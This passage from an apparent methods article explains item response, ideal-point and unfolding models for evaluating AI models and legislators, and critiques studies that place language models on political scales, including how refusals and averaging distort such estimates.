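A further simulation used ten systems and ten items in 150 combinations of missing data and difficulty gap. In the most extreme combination, with 70% of the cells missing and a difficulty gap of 5, the rank correlation for averages fell to its lowest value, 0.24, when stronger and weaker systems faced different items. When cells were missing at random, it never fell below 0.77. The 2PL stayed at 0.993 or above. Across all conditions with at least 40% of the cells missing, averages had a mean correlation of about 0.88 when stronger and weaker systems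 faced different items and 0.94 when cells were missing at random.

Kang acknowledges that the simulated answers came from a 2PL, which favours the method under test. The comparison shows that averages can fail when ability and difficulty are separate but the tests are unevenly distributed, not that a 2PL would recover the right ranking from real data.

The low noise in the data used to fit the 2PL is another reason not to expect a correlation of 0.993 in practice. Each filled cell in the larger simulation summarised 100 attempts, so the standard error of its success rate was at most five percentage points. Filled cells in the four examples summarised between 200 and 1,000 attempts. Many AI evaluations record one answer per cell, and extra attempts add no information if the model always gives the same answer. Kang's fit also used priors on the positions and the item parameters, and needed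 some overlap, with each system tested on at least two items and each item attempted by at least three systems.

Kang recommends always reporting both averages and item response scores. Evaluators should rely on the averages when more than 95% of the cells are filled and the difficulty gap is small, and on the item response scores otherwise. Under this rule, they would rely on item response scores for LiveCodeBench, where 88.8% of the cells are filled. They could also rank the models only on the problems that all of them attempted, which removes the uneven coverage without estimating item parameters.

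### Priors on the item parameters

A prior on discrimination keeps its estimate finite. In the example with four AI models, suppose that log a has a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5. This prior implies that about 95% of items have a discrimination between 0.4 and 2.7. With b fixed at 0, the most probable value of a given the perfect split is about 1.26. It rises to about 2.2 if the prior's standard deviation is 1.

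The answers are the same in both cases and suggest that the discrimination isn't low, but the prior largely determines its value. Relying on the prior is a reasonable way to keep one lucky item from dominating a ranking, but the resulting number is weak evidence about the item. Before calling an item unusually sharp, an evaluator should try more than one prior and report how much the estimate changes.

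Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used a log-normal prior on discrimination, the same type as in the example, and a normal prior on each item's intercept, which combines its difficulty and discrimination. They say that a fit without such priors is usually unstable for tables of this shape, and they checked their own by fitting two halves of their set of AI models separately. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) estimates fewer parameters because it doesn't give each item a separate discrimination. It uses standard normal priors and several attempts per cell, and adds a guessing parameter for multiple-choice benchmarks. Leaving out separate discriminations avoids extreme estimates of them but risks missing real differences between items.

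Software can use a prior and still not report how uncertain an estimate is. If it reports only the most probable value, it will give 1.26 for our item with no sign that the data barely determine it. For the neural estimator, *Laplace-PSN-IRT* places a normal distribution around the values in the last layers of the trained network, so each estimate comes with a range.

### Probabilities in place of right or wrong

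We can also get more information from each answer. A language model generates text by assigning a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. If it has to answer a multiple-choice question immediately with a letter, we can record the probability it assigns to the correct letter. This distinguishes a model that gave the correct option 95% from one that gave it 51%, though both would score 1 if answers were only marked right or wrong.

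Takayama and Shimizu put these probabilities into the usual 2PL likelihood. For a single answer, they replace x, which is 0 or 1, with the probability q:

q log P + (1 − q) log(1 − P).

Using the probabilities can also keep an estimated discrimination from growing without limit. Suppose the item that split the four models perfectly has two options, and the models give the correct one probabilities of 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9. Scoring each model's preferred option would produce the same perfect split. Fitting the probabilities instead gives a best estimate of about 1.33 for a, even without a prior.

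In their simulations, Takayama and Shimizu varied the number of respondents, N, from 25 to 1,000 and repeated each condition 100 times. From 100 respondents upwards, errors in the item parameters fell roughly in proportion to 1/√N for both right-or-wrong answers and probabilities, and were smaller with probabilities. Adding 50 models with probabilities to 100 models scored as right or wrong gave slightly better item estimates than adding another 100 scored as right or wrong. Estimates of the original 100 models' positions improved only modestly, because their own answers hadn't changed.

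When Takayama and Shimizu started with 100 models with probabilities and added models scored as right or wrong, the item estimates at first got worse. The method gave every observation equal weight, so noisy answers diluted the precise ones. The results also depend on how variable the simulated probabilities were, which Takayama and Shimizu chose without calibrating to real systems, so the advantage of 50 models over 100 may not hold in general.

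Evaluators also often lack access to the probabilities. Some companies don't release them through their APIs, and models that reason at length before answering don't have a direct next-token probability for the final answer. Evaluators therefore probably can't use probabilities for many of the strongest systems. They can still include those systems by combining probabilities and right-or-wrong results in a single fit, but systems without available probabilities contribute only right-or-wrong results.

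### What simulation cannot establish

A simulation can show that a method fails even when its assumptions are true, as Jiang, Kwon and colleagues' does for small sets of models, but it can't show that real AI models meet those assumptions. Taking parameters from real benchmarks makes the simulated difficulties and abilities more realistic, but an item response model still generates the answers. Real models may differ in both mathematics and reading, or have memorised some of the questions, and a simulation can show the effect of such features only if researchers think to include them.

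Checking the assumptions requires real response tables. For example, *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* ranks AI models by success rate and items by how often models solve them, then measures how well the answers agree with the ordering that a one-parameter model implies.

Takayama and Shimizu's own method relies on an assumption that held in their simulation but failed on real results. They assume that a model's probabilities and its right-or-wrong scores have the same average for a given position and item, and they generated their artificial data that way. They then combined two public collections of results on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test. One recorded probabilities for thousands of models, and the other recorded right or wrong answers at temperature 0. For the 22 models in both, the right-or-wrong answers tended to give higher positions than the probabilities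 did. Much of this difference is expected, because at temperature 0 a model that gives the correct option 60% and the only alternative 40% always chooses correctly, so it scores 1 rather than 0.6. When they converted the probabilities into choices, overall accuracy came much closer to the other collection's, though differences remained for individual models and subjects.

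## Ideal-point models for items without a correct answer

A vote on a tax bill has no correct answer, so ability can't explain how legislators vote. Political scientists assume instead that each legislator has an *ideal point*, the position they like best on a scale of policies, and tends to vote for the outcome closer to it. Poole and Rosenthal used this idea to model recorded votes in *A Spatial Model for Legislative Roll Call Analysis* (1985). Duck-Mayr and Montgomery's *Ends Against the Middle* credits Clinton, Jackman and Rivers's *The Statistical Analysis of Roll Call Data* (2004) with a short proof that such preferences lead to an ordinary item response curve when there are two options.

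### From preferences to the 2PL

Suppose a bill would move tax policy to the point y, and policy will be at n if the bill fails. A legislator whose ideal point is θ gets a utility of −(θ − y)² if the bill passes and −(θ − n)² if it fails. Because the distance is squared, an outcome two units away is four times as bad as one that is one unit away. The utility of "yes" minus the utility of "no" is

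(θ − n)² − (θ − y)² = 2(y − n)(θ − (y + n)/2).

The θ² terms cancel, which leaves a straight line in θ. Legislators don't always vote for the closer outcome, so we add some random noise to each utility. If the difference between the two noise terms follows a logistic distribution, then

P(yes) = σ(2(y − n)(θ − (y + n)/2)).

This is the 2PL with a = 2(y − n) and b = (y + n)/2. The "difficulty" b is the midpoint between the two outcomes, where a legislator is indifferent. Lei and Rodriguez (2026), in *Modeling Ordinal Survey Data with Unfolding Models*, use the same algebra with normally distributed noise. They justify the squared distance because it approximates other smooth utility functions and simplifies computation.

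With y = 1 and n = 0, the discrimination is 2 and the midpoint is 0.5.

| Ideal point θ | Utility if it passes | Utility if it fails | Difference | Chance of "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −4 | −1 | −3 | 5% |
| 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 27% |
| 0.5 | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 | 73% |
| 3 | −4 | −9 | 5 | 99% |

The legislator at 3 is more likely to vote for the bill than the legislator at 1, even though the bill gives the legislator at 1 exactly what they want. The bill falls two units short of what the legislator at 3 wants, but its failure would be even worse for them. The curve keeps rising past 1 only because legislators compare the bill with what happens if it fails.

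If the bill would instead move policy to −1, then a = −2 and b = −0.5. So a negative discrimination, which in a mathematics test suggests a faulty item, here means that the "yes" outcome is on the left. A discrimination near zero can mean that the two outcomes are close together. It can also mean that the votes depend mostly on something else, such as a factory in a legislator's district. Such influences count as noise, and doubling the size of the noise halves a.

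### What the scale means

Neither end of an ideal-point scale is better than the other. Analysts set its direction with an anchor, a respondent or item whose side they already know. In the software that Duck-Mayr and Montgomery used for the standard voting model, the user names a conservative legislator for each dimension. For the first dimension, they named Andy Biggs, a Republican whom existing estimates placed furthest to the right. Lei and Rodriguez estimate the positions, then fix the sign of one chosen respondent's position. The anchor should be far from the centre, because noise could put a moderate on either side of zero, which might reverse the whole scale.

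The fit finds whichever dimension best separates the respondents in the table, and an anchor doesn't determine what that dimension is about. *Two Fault Lines* (2026), a study of crowd-written fact-checks on the social network X, repeats a warning from research on legislatures. When parties are strongly polarised, one dimension fits the votes well even if the legislators differ on several separate issues. A good one-dimensional fit may therefore reflect party loyalty more than what individual legislators want.

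A respondent's estimated position can also change with the number of dimensions and the choice of votes. *Text-Based Ideal Points* (2020) fitted a one-dimensional model to US Senate votes and estimated that Bernie Sanders was fairly moderate. DW-NOMINATE, a widely used set of positions estimated from recorded votes in Congress, uses two dimensions and covers several Senate sessions, and it ranked him as the third-most extreme Democrat.

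### Statements that both extremes reject

In 2019, after more than 540 House votes, DW-NOMINATE placed Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez among the most conservative House Democrats, even though she belonged to the Democratic Socialists of America and publicly supported some of the most left-wing proposals in Congress. Duck-Mayr and Montgomery trace the error to votes in which she and the Republicans opposed the same bill for opposite reasons.

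One was a funding bill to avoid a government shutdown, which passed by 300 votes to 128. Conservative Republicans opposed it because it didn't pay for a border wall, while Ocasio-Cortez and three allies, known as "the Squad", opposed it because it didn't cut funding for border detention enough. In the standard model, voting together is evidence of similar positions, so votes like this one move her estimated position towards the Republicans.

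These members rejected the bill because it was too far from what they wanted, rather than only comparing it with what would happen if it failed. An agree-or-disagree statement invites the same kind of judgement, since it doesn't name an alternative. Questionnaires for language models often consist of such statements, so the problem may well be more common there than in Congress. Asking a language model to choose between two stated policies comes closer to the comparison that the standard ideal-point model assumes.

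Suppose three respondents at −2, 0 and 2 read "Taxes should stay as they are", and only the one in the middle agrees. The best-fitting 2PL curve is flat and gives each of them a 33% chance of agreeing. The item appears uninformative even though it separates the centre from the extremes perfectly. Duck-Mayr and Montgomery found a similar pattern in a Supreme Court case about Maryland's income tax. Two of the most conservative justices and two liberal ones dissented on opposite grounds, and the standard model's curve for the case was nearly flat. In about a quarter of the cases they studied, the most extreme justices on both sides voted together.

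### Unfolding models

An *unfolding model* lets agreement peak at a statement's own position and fall on both sides. Duck-Mayr and Montgomery use the generalized graded unfolding model, which Roberts, Donoghue and Laughlin introduced in 2000. It splits each answer into two hidden ones. A respondent can disagree from below because the statement is too far right for them, or from above because it is too far left. Agreement is split the same way. We see only "agree" or "disagree", so the model adds the probabilities of the two hidden versions of each answer.

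For a statement at position δ, let d = θ − δ. With two possible answers, the chance of agreement is

P = (e^(a(d − τ)) + e^(a(2d − τ))) / (1 + e^(a(d − τ)) + e^(a(2d − τ)) + e^(3ad)).

The four terms in the denominator stand for disagreeing from below, agreeing from below, agreeing from above and disagreeing from above. The first term dominates when d is large and negative, and the last when d is large and positive. The threshold τ controls how far agreement extends from the statement. With a = 2 and τ = −1, a respondent has an 88% chance of agreeing exactly at the statement's position, 53% one unit away in either direction and 12% two units away.

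The drawback is that disagreement is ambiguous. If a respondent rejects a statement at 0, positions of −2 and 2 explain the answer equally well, and answers to other items are needed to tell which is right. A "yes" to the tax bill in the earlier example would point to 2, because a respondent there is about 140 times as likely to vote for it as one at −2. If every statement in a questionnaire were at 0, the answers could not distinguish left-leaning respondents from right-leaning ones.

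Duck-Mayr and Montgomery fitted the unfolding model to 433 House members and 472 votes. It placed the Squad as by far the most liberal members. Overall, it classified 95.3% of votes correctly, compared with 95.2% for the one-dimensional standard model. The improvement was much larger for the Squad's votes on the final passage of bills, where accuracy rose from 88.8% to 95.5%. So the standard model is nearly as good at predicting the average vote but can badly misplace a few extreme members. The unfolding model also gives nearly the same positions as the standard model when the standard model is correct. On votes simulated from the standard model, with 100 respondents and 400 items, the two sets of positions correlated at 0.997.

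A second dimension, such as distrust of party leaders, could also explain why the two extremes vote together. Duck-Mayr and Montgomery simulated votes with two dimensions and found that the unfolding positions still matched the first dimension of the standard model, with a correlation of 0.99. They admit that one could construct data in which a second dimension looks like opposition from both ends. Their best evidence against that explanation in Congress is that members from the two extremes gave opposite reasons for their votes. An evaluator could look for similar evidence by asking a language model to explain each disagreement, although its explanation may not be what produced the answer.

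Lei and Rodriguez object that the graded unfolding model assumes respondents equally far from a statement on either side are equally likely to disagree with it. They also object that the model can't represent a statement that both extremes accept and the centre rejects, such as "Taxes should change", unless the analyst reverses the coding. Their ordinal probit unfolding model gives the answer at one end of the agreement scale a single point on the line and every other answer two points, one on each side. A respondent chooses the answer with the highest utility, which is again based on squared distance plus noise. The two sides don't have to be symmetrical, and the program can estimate which end of the agreement scale belongs in the middle.

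Lei and Rodriguez tested their model on a survey in which 2,621 Americans answered ten questions about immigration. One statement offered undocumented immigrants a way to stay legally if they met conditions such as learning English and paying a large fine. Respondents on the right could object to the legal status, and respondents on the left to the conditions. Under both unfolding models, estimated agreement peaked in the middle. Estimated disagreement was about equal at the two ends under the graded model, but much milder among the most liberal respondents under their model, which seems more plausible.

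On this survey, the standard model's ranking of respondents appeared unrelated to the party they identified with, while both unfolding models largely separated Democrats from Republicans. On a measure of fit that penalises complexity, where lower is better, the standard model scored 77,064, the graded unfolding model 69,431 and Lei and Rodriguez's model 68,591.

This was a favourable test for unfolding, because the survey's designers expected most items to draw disagreement from both ends. Even so, one position per person doesn't account for how the answers go together, whichever curve we use. For each of the 45 pairs of questions, Lei and Rodriguez checked whether the observed rank correlation between the answers fell within the model's 95% range. It did for only 29 pairs under their own model and for 24 under each of the other two.

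### Language models as respondents

Language models often decline to take a political stance, so researchers have to decide how to handle the missing responses. *Framing the Narrative* resubmits failed prompts of one type up to five times and leaves out those that never produce a usable answer. *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?* (Wachter, Radloff and colleagues, 2025) instead treats declining as a behaviour to measure.

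The researchers wrote 105 statements about economic and social policy and revised them after a review by eight experts and peers. One statement was "The government should prioritize opportunities for economic growth over economic equality." The respondents were ChatGPT 3.5, the small model Llama 3.2 1B, and two more versions of each, which the researchers trained and instructed to express liberal or conservative views. Each of the six models responded to every statement 105 times in free text. Another language model then sorted the responses into four levels of agreement or "prefer not to answer".

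The first stage of the analysis fits a 2PL that scores whether a language model declines to answer, so θ measures its tendency to avoid political statements. The second stage uses only the remaining answers. It fits a generalized partial credit model, which extends the 2PL to several ordered answers, and gives each language model a second θ that places it on a scale from left to right. The table shows how often each version declined.

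| Language model | Unmodified | Trained to be liberal | Trained to be conservative |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 3.5 | 92.6% | 0.4% | 1.7% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 55.0% | 3.5% | 12.6% |

When the unmodified models did answer, their positions fell between those of the liberal and conservative versions. Wachter and colleagues conclude that off-the-shelf language models are less ideologically biased than earlier studies claimed.

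The first stage supports the narrower claim that these two models often avoided taking sides when asked in this way. The categories had no neutral option, so an answer that fairly set out both sides probably counted as declining. Both models are now old, and current systems may have very different rates.

The second stage is weaker evidence of balance. ChatGPT took a stance on only about eight statements per run. If every item had a discrimination of 1 and was perfectly matched to the model's position, eight answers would give a standard error of about 0.7, compared with 0.2 for all 105. Those eight may also be the least controversial statements. The 630 answers to each statement come from only six language models, too few to show how such models differ in general.

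The choice of respondents also helped determine the scale. The researchers had built four of the six to disagree along left-right lines, so the dimension that best separated all six was bound to be close to left versus right. A different dimension might better separate a group of unmodified models. Falling between two deliberately partisan versions doesn't show that a model is neutral, and a middle position can also come from strong stances that cancel out.

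Kabir (2025), in *When Models Refuse*, fitted ideal points to two language models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. The 126 items were two-choice political questions on twelve topics. Kabir scored liberal answers as 1 and conservative answers as 0, and recorded refusals as missing. Each model answered as itself, as a liberal and as a conservative. In each role, the prompt contained liberal arguments, conservative arguments or no arguments, giving nine conditions. The first dimension accounted for about 40% of the variance in the answers.

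The estimated positions varied most when the prompts contained conservative instructions or arguments. Kabir also pushed the models left or right by directly changing their internal activity. Gemma's positions then formed separate liberal and conservative clusters, while Llama's overlapped because it mostly responded by refusing more often rather than giving conservative answers. Because these positions only describe how far two models moved in response to such prompts and changes, they don't place language models in general on a political scale.

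The project page for the statistical model behind this work, *Mapping LLM Ideology with Multidimensional IRT*, reports that the model's main dimension correlated at 0.98 with DW-NOMINATE. Because DW-NOMINATE measures legislators, the correlation is evidence that the method can recover a known political scale, but it doesn't show where any language model stands. The page also reports that recovery of the latent structure ranged from about 10% to about 56%, depending on what the prior assumed about correlations between the discriminations.

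Even for legislators, a correlation of 0.98 may overstate a method's accuracy. *Large Language Models Can Be Used to Estimate the Latent Positions* (2023) scored US senators by having ChatGPT compare them in pairs. The scores correlated with DW-NOMINATE at 0.967 overall, but at only 0.838 among Democrats and 0.649 among Republicans. A method that reliably separates the two parties can have a very high overall correlation even if it ranks members within each party much less accurately. Studies that validate a method against DW-NOMINATE should therefore also report the correlation within each party.

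### Whether a model that declines has a position

Ideal-point software estimates a position even for a language model that declines every item. With a standard normal prior and refusals treated as missing, the estimate is exactly zero, and its standard error is 1, the same as before the model was asked anything. A chart without error bars would therefore be misleading, because it would make this model look like a model with centrist views.

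One view is that such a model has no position, because a position summarises answers and the model gives none. Users who ask it about politics won't encounter a leaning, which is close to Wachter and colleagues' argument about ChatGPT. Their partisan versions don't reveal a hidden stance either, because the training and instructions that nearly eliminated refusals also supplied the opinions the models expressed.

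Kabir gives another reason to doubt that every refusal reflects a stance. A model may refuse because it lacks the internal representations needed to argue from its assigned perspective. Kabir used sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into separate features, and found that the average statement activated 7.3 times as many features in Gemma as in Llama. Switching off 71 political features in Gemma sharply increased its refusals on most topics.

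The experiment shows that damage to political features can cause refusals, but not that Llama's refusals have this cause, since safety training could also produce them. Kabir acknowledges that switching features off may have removed some general ability to follow instructions. The prompts also told the models to argue under pressure or play a role, and failing to speak as a conservative is different from having no view when asked directly.

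The opposing view is that refusals are part of a model's political behaviour, especially when they are selective. Suppose a language model endorses statements in favour of gun control but declines to comment on statements against it. Leaving out the refusals discards half of that pattern. Azzopardi and Moshfeghi (2025), in *POW*, argue that representing a model's position as a single point hides the boundaries of what it will say. They instead describe the position as a range covering the views the model will endorse, stay neutral on or refuse to endorse.

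Selective refusal also biases the usual estimates. Kabir found that Llama often refused when told to take a conservative stance, particularly on contentious social topics. If it refuses the items on which it would have been most conservative or most liberal, the remaining answers give a distorted estimate of its position. Treating refusals as missing data is safe only if, once we know the model's position, its chance of refusing doesn't depend on the answer it would have given.

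The second view seems right about selective refusals, and the first about a language model that declines nearly everything. Evaluators can record declining as a separate answer, so they don't have to choose between the two views before fitting a statistical model. Duck-Mayr and Montgomery did something similar with the Supreme Court by separating justices who only joined the majority opinion from those who also wrote or joined a concurring one. The average uncertainty in the justices' estimated positions fell from 0.215 to 0.189, although part of that drop probably came from having 276 usable cases instead of 203. For language models, the fitted curves would then show whether those at particular positions are more likely to decline a statement. If refusal is unrelated to position, evaluators can report the refusal rate separately, next to the number of items used for each estimate.

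## How an average can hide opposed positions

A language model can take a strong stance on every item and still have an average score in the middle of the scale. Suppose evaluators give three models six policy statements and score each answer from −2 (strongly liberal) to +2 (strongly conservative). The answers below are invented.

| Model | Tax 1 | Tax 2 | Tax 3 | Policing 1 | Policing 2 | Policing 3 | Average | Standard deviation |
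|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +2 | +2 | +2 | −2 | −2 | −2 | 0 | 2 |
| B | −2 | −2 | −2 | +2 | +2 | +2 | 0 | 2 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Models A, B and C all average 0, but A and B give opposite answers to every item, so their model correlation is −1. C's correlation with either of them is undefined because its answers don't vary. A user who asks about taxes would get opposite views from A and B, which the averages don't show.

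### How answers cancel

The way answers are coded can produce this table by accident. Suppose +2 means "strongly agree" regardless of a statement's political direction, and the tax statements propose conservative policies while the policing statements propose liberal ones. Then A's answers are consistently conservative and B's are consistently liberal. Reverse-scoring the policing statements moves A's average to +2 and B's to −2. It also makes the correlation between A and B undefined, because neither model's scores vary across the six items.

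If the coding is right, A really is conservative on taxes and liberal on policing, and reverse-scoring would be a mistake. In *Beyond Prompt Brittleness*, Ceron, Falk and colleagues found a similar mixture when they gave six language models statements from voting-advice questionnaires in seven European countries. The larger models supported environmental protection, a bigger welfare state and a liberal society, but also law and order, which is usually a right-wing cause. Those models are now old, so the result is better evidence that such mixtures occur than of what positions current models hold.

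Answers can also cancel out before we calculate a score for any single model. If we average A and B item by item, we get 0 on every item, exactly like C, so even the item scores no longer show the disagreement. The same happens when we average over runs or prompts. An extreme case is the base version of Mistral Nemo (the model before chatbot training), which Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) excluded from their analysis in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*. It answered "support" to every item when that option came first and "oppose" to every item when the order was reversed. Averaging over the two orders would have placed it exactly in the center on every issue.

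Ceron and colleagues note that some earlier studies averaged over repeated responses or paraphrases. Ceron's team instead generated 30 responses to each prompt and kept a statement only if the model's stance stayed consistent across resampling, paraphrase, negation and reordered answer options. This avoids mistaking an unstable stance for a moderate one, but the remaining statements may cover some issues poorly.

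### What a one-dimensional model repairs

To fit a 2PL to the example, we can score conservative answers as 1 and liberal answers as 0. Model A's pattern is then 1,1,1,0,0,0 and B's is 0,0,0,1,1,1. We leave out C because it never gives a conservative or liberal answer.

The fitted positions of A and B depend on the other models in the fit. If models that are conservative on taxes tend to be liberal on policing, the tax items get positive discriminations and the policing items negative ones. With discriminations of 1 and −1, difficulties of 0 and a standard normal prior, A's position is 1.29 and B's is −1.29, even though their averages are the same.

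Signed discriminations can correct inconsistent coding in the same way, but not if the models differ mainly in how readily they agree with statements, as they did on Meyer and colleagues' neuroticism items. On those items, a 2PL would probably give the worried and calm statements the same sign, and the trait it estimated would be a tendency to agree.

Suppose instead that models that answer conservatively on taxes also tend to answer conservatively on policing, as American voters do. All six discriminations are then positive. If each discrimination equals 1, then models A and B, like every other model with three conservative answers, have a weighted total of 3 and therefore a position of 0.

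When views on taxes and policing are unrelated across models, no single trait can represent both. The Rasch model weights the items equally and again puts A and B at 0. A 2PL may instead measure mainly one issue, such as taxes, and give the policing items discriminations near zero. A and B would then get different positions, but these would describe only their views on taxes, not their overall ideology. Separate traits for the two issues would preserve each model's position on both.

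No fit can recover a disagreement that someone averaged away beforehand, so evaluators should store each run and each prompt as a separate record.

### Language models on an American survey

Aldahoul and colleagues argue that language models look moderate overall because their strongly partisan positions on different issues offset one another. They compared 43 models with members of Congress, Supreme Court justices and 60,000 respondents to the 2022 Cooperative Election Study, a survey of Americans. To compare the models with the respondents, they used 46 of the survey's policy questions, covering eight issue areas. They told each model to pretend to be a US voter and answer in one word, such as "support" or "oppose".

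They placed voters and models on one scale using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted total of the answers that captures the most variation. That total explained 32% of the variation. They then repeated the analysis for each issue and rescaled the results so that 0 is the average strong Democrat and 1 is the average strong Republican. The table gives the issue scores for four models, with averages and standard deviations calculated from them. It gives no standard deviation for the median voter because medians on separate issues may not describe any real person.

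| Issue | Median voter | Claude 4.5 Haiku | Phi 3.5 MoE | GPT-4o | Mistral Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthcare | 0.39 | 0.49 | −0.21 | −0.21 | −0.21 |
| Gun control | 0.33 | 0.43 | 1.13 | −0.02 | 0.06 |
| Immigration | 0.44 | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.46 |
| Abortion | 0.26 | 0.01 | 0.65 | −0.34 | −0.34 |
| Climate | 0.14 | 0.13 | −0.65 | −0.26 | −0.26 |
| Policing | 0.43 | 0.19 | 1.45 | −0.52 | 0.84 |
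| Spending | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.02 | −0.24 | −0.05 |
| Executive orders | 0.17 | 0.11 | −0.15 | −0.15 | 0.11 |
| Average | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.28 | −0.22 | −0.04 |
| Standard deviation | – | 0.27 | 0.68 | 0.16 | 0.38 |

Claude 4.5 Haiku and Phi 3.5 MoE both have averages across issues close to the median voter's. Haiku falls between the two parties' strong supporters on every issue, while Phi 3.5 MoE is more liberal than strong Democrats on climate and more conservative than strong Republicans on guns and policing. Averaging over models can also hide opposed positions. Phi 4, a newer model in the same family, scores −0.55 on policing, so the two Phi models average 0.45, almost the same as the median voter's 0.43.

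However, Phi 3.5 MoE is unusual. About half of the issue scores are more liberal than the average strong Democrat's, and only about 3% are more conservative than the average strong Republican's. The 2022 results include 12 scores that conservative, from ten of the 39 models with usable answers. On the overall scale, every model is on the Democratic side, and some are well to the left of the average strong Democrat. So most of these models don't look moderate on the survey, and strong positions on opposite sides explain the averages of only a minority.

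The issue scores are also coarse. The immigration score comes from four questions, and 33 of the 39 models score exactly 0.00, 0.50 or 0.94. One changed answer can apparently move a model about half the distance between strong Democrats and strong Republicans. Such changes are plausible because rewording the instruction changed some answers in nearly every model.

### A measure of inconsistency that repeats the average

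To measure inconsistency, Aldahoul and colleagues coded each conservative answer as +1 and each liberal one as −1, then took the variance of each respondent's answers. The median voter had a variance of about 0.79. Strong partisans averaged 0.61 and the language models 0.60.

With this coding, the variance adds nothing to the average. Every answer squared is 1, so if m is the average answer,

variance = 1 − m².

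Any respondent whose answers average 0 has a variance of 1, whether they hold strong opposed views, hold moderate views or answer at random. A respondent who gives about 18% conservative answers has a variance of 0.60, no matter which questions they answer that way. The comparison therefore shows that the language models answered about as one-sidedly as strong partisans, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the models' positions offset one another.

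Aldahoul and colleagues also suggest that chatbot training made the models' positions more coherent as well as more liberal. Llama 3.1 70B, for example, gave 26% conservative answers before this training and 17% after it, while its variance fell from 0.77 to 0.57. The formula gives exactly these variances for 26% and 17%, so the drop reflects the shift to the left and isn't separate evidence of coherence.

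Aldahoul and colleagues' check with a 2PL has a similar problem. They fitted the model to the same 46 items and used 1 divided by the standard error of θ as a second measure of inconsistency. Strong partisans scored about 4.5 and the median voter about 5.6. But the standard error is smallest where the items give the most information, which they acknowledge is the middle of this scale. Two respondents who answered every item and have the same weighted total get the same position and standard error, even if one is a consistent centrist and the other resembles model A.

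For votes in Congress and Supreme Court cases, they coded each model's answer by whether it matched the majority of Republicans or of Democrats. The median variance was 0.66 for bills and 0.99 for cases. A variance of 0.99 means an almost even split, which could come from strong opposed positions or from answers unrelated to party. They favour the second explanation, suggesting that the text of a case rarely makes clear which side is conservative.

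Their best evidence of cancellation comes from real conversations, because responses in that test could be judged neutral. They took political questions that users had asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, gave them to five other models, and had three language models judge all the responses. The table covers 883 conversations.

| Responses | Conservative | Neutral | Liberal | Liberal minus conservative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
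| Original GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | 6.5% | 80.8% | 12.8% | 6.3 points |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 13.4% | 66.2% | 20.4% | 7.1 points |

The net leans are nearly equal, but Grok took a side much more often. It leaned conservative on war and surveillance and liberal on criminal justice. The judges agreed only modestly with one another, and roughly a third of Grok's conservative responses came from prompts about alternate histories involving Nazis, so these results aren't a profile of its views on ordinary policy. Still, a neutral category helps because a table of only liberal and conservative answers would not have shown how often each model stayed neutral.

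Opposed positions on a survey don't necessarily affect users. In an experiment with 1,523 Americans, Aldahoul and colleagues used the issue scores to pick conservative-leaning and liberal-leaning models for each topic. Three-minute conversations had no detectable effect on people's views when the models weren't told to argue a side, and only about half of those conversations ended on the side that the model's score implied. Telling a model to argue one side raised its effect by 10.6 percentage points.

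### Whether human moderates are centrists

Political scientists disagree about people in the same way. Many Americans give a mix of liberal and conservative answers to policy questions, and *Moderates* (Fowler, Hill and colleagues, 2022) argues that most of them are genuine centrists. Mixed answers can come from a single moderate view. For example, someone who wants mild gun control may support background checks (a liberal answer) and oppose a ban on handguns (a conservative answer).

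To separate centrists from other people with mixed answers, they fitted a mixture model, which treats the respondents as a blend of several types and estimates how likely each person is to belong to each one. The types differ in the chance of answering "yes" to an item:

- For one-dimensional respondents, P follows the 2PL.
- For respondents whose views don't follow one dimension, P = λ, where λ differs between items but is the same for everyone of this type.
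- For inattentive respondents, P = 0.5.

Here, a moderate is a respondent whose views fit a single ideological dimension and whose position on it is near the middle. In Fowler (2022), nearly three-quarters of almost 300,000 respondents had views that fit a single dimension, and most of those were moderate.

Broockman and Lauderdale (2025), in a reply also titled *Moderates*, object that the second type is too narrow. It allows only one pattern of views, while the one-dimensional type covers a range of patterns along a line. In the six-item example, suppose λ is 0.8 for the tax items and 0.2 for the policing items. Model A's answers then have a 26% chance under the second type, and B's have a 0.006% chance. Each has a 1.6% chance under the inattentive type, and also under the one-dimensional type at a position of 0 if every item has a = 1 and b = 0. The mixture model would correctly classify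 A as not fitting one dimension. But it would probably classify B, which fits no better, as a one-dimensional moderate, because the one-dimensional type is by far the largest.

Broockman and Lauderdale tested this by simulating 15,000 people who answered five questions on each of 15 issues. In every group, a third of people's true views on the issues were moderate.

| Simulated group | Classified as one-dimensional | Classified as one-dimensional and moderate |
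|---|---|---|
| Views on the 15 issues are unrelated | 75% | 44% |
| Ideology determines half the variation | 88% | 24% |
| Ideology determines all the variation | 94% | 18% |

The people with unrelated views were the most likely to count as moderates. In another test, Broockman and Lauderdale generated data with the same correlations between items as the real surveys but only one type of respondent. The mixture model still classified about the same share of respondents as one-dimensional as it had in the real data. So we can't infer how many people of each type there are from the finding that three-quarters of Americans fit one ideology.

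This doesn't prove that mixed answers come from strong opposed views. As evidence that they do, Broockman and Lauderdale cite a 2016 study by Broockman that asked about a range of policies on each issue. On the typical issue, only 18% of voters supported a policy more moderate than both parties', and people with mixed views were no more likely to do so than consistent liberals or conservatives. Answers to direct questions seem to be better evidence than a classification that depends on which types the analyst allowed, and they suggest that people's opposed views often cancel out in an average.

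Broockman and Lauderdale recommend offering moderate options on each issue and asking the same people again later. A yes-or-no question can't identify moderates because it makes everyone pick a side. Surveying thousands of people repeatedly is expensive, but asking a language model about five policy options in many wordings costs very little, so evaluators have less excuse for relying on yes-or-no items.

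### When an average is the right summary

Model A's six answers do average 0, but that doesn't make A a centrist. Averages have some advantages over fitted positions. Anyone can check an average with a spreadsheet. Adding ten models to a study doesn't change the existing averages, but it can change every item parameter in a 2PL, and therefore every fitted position. An average also doesn't require the items to share a latent trait.

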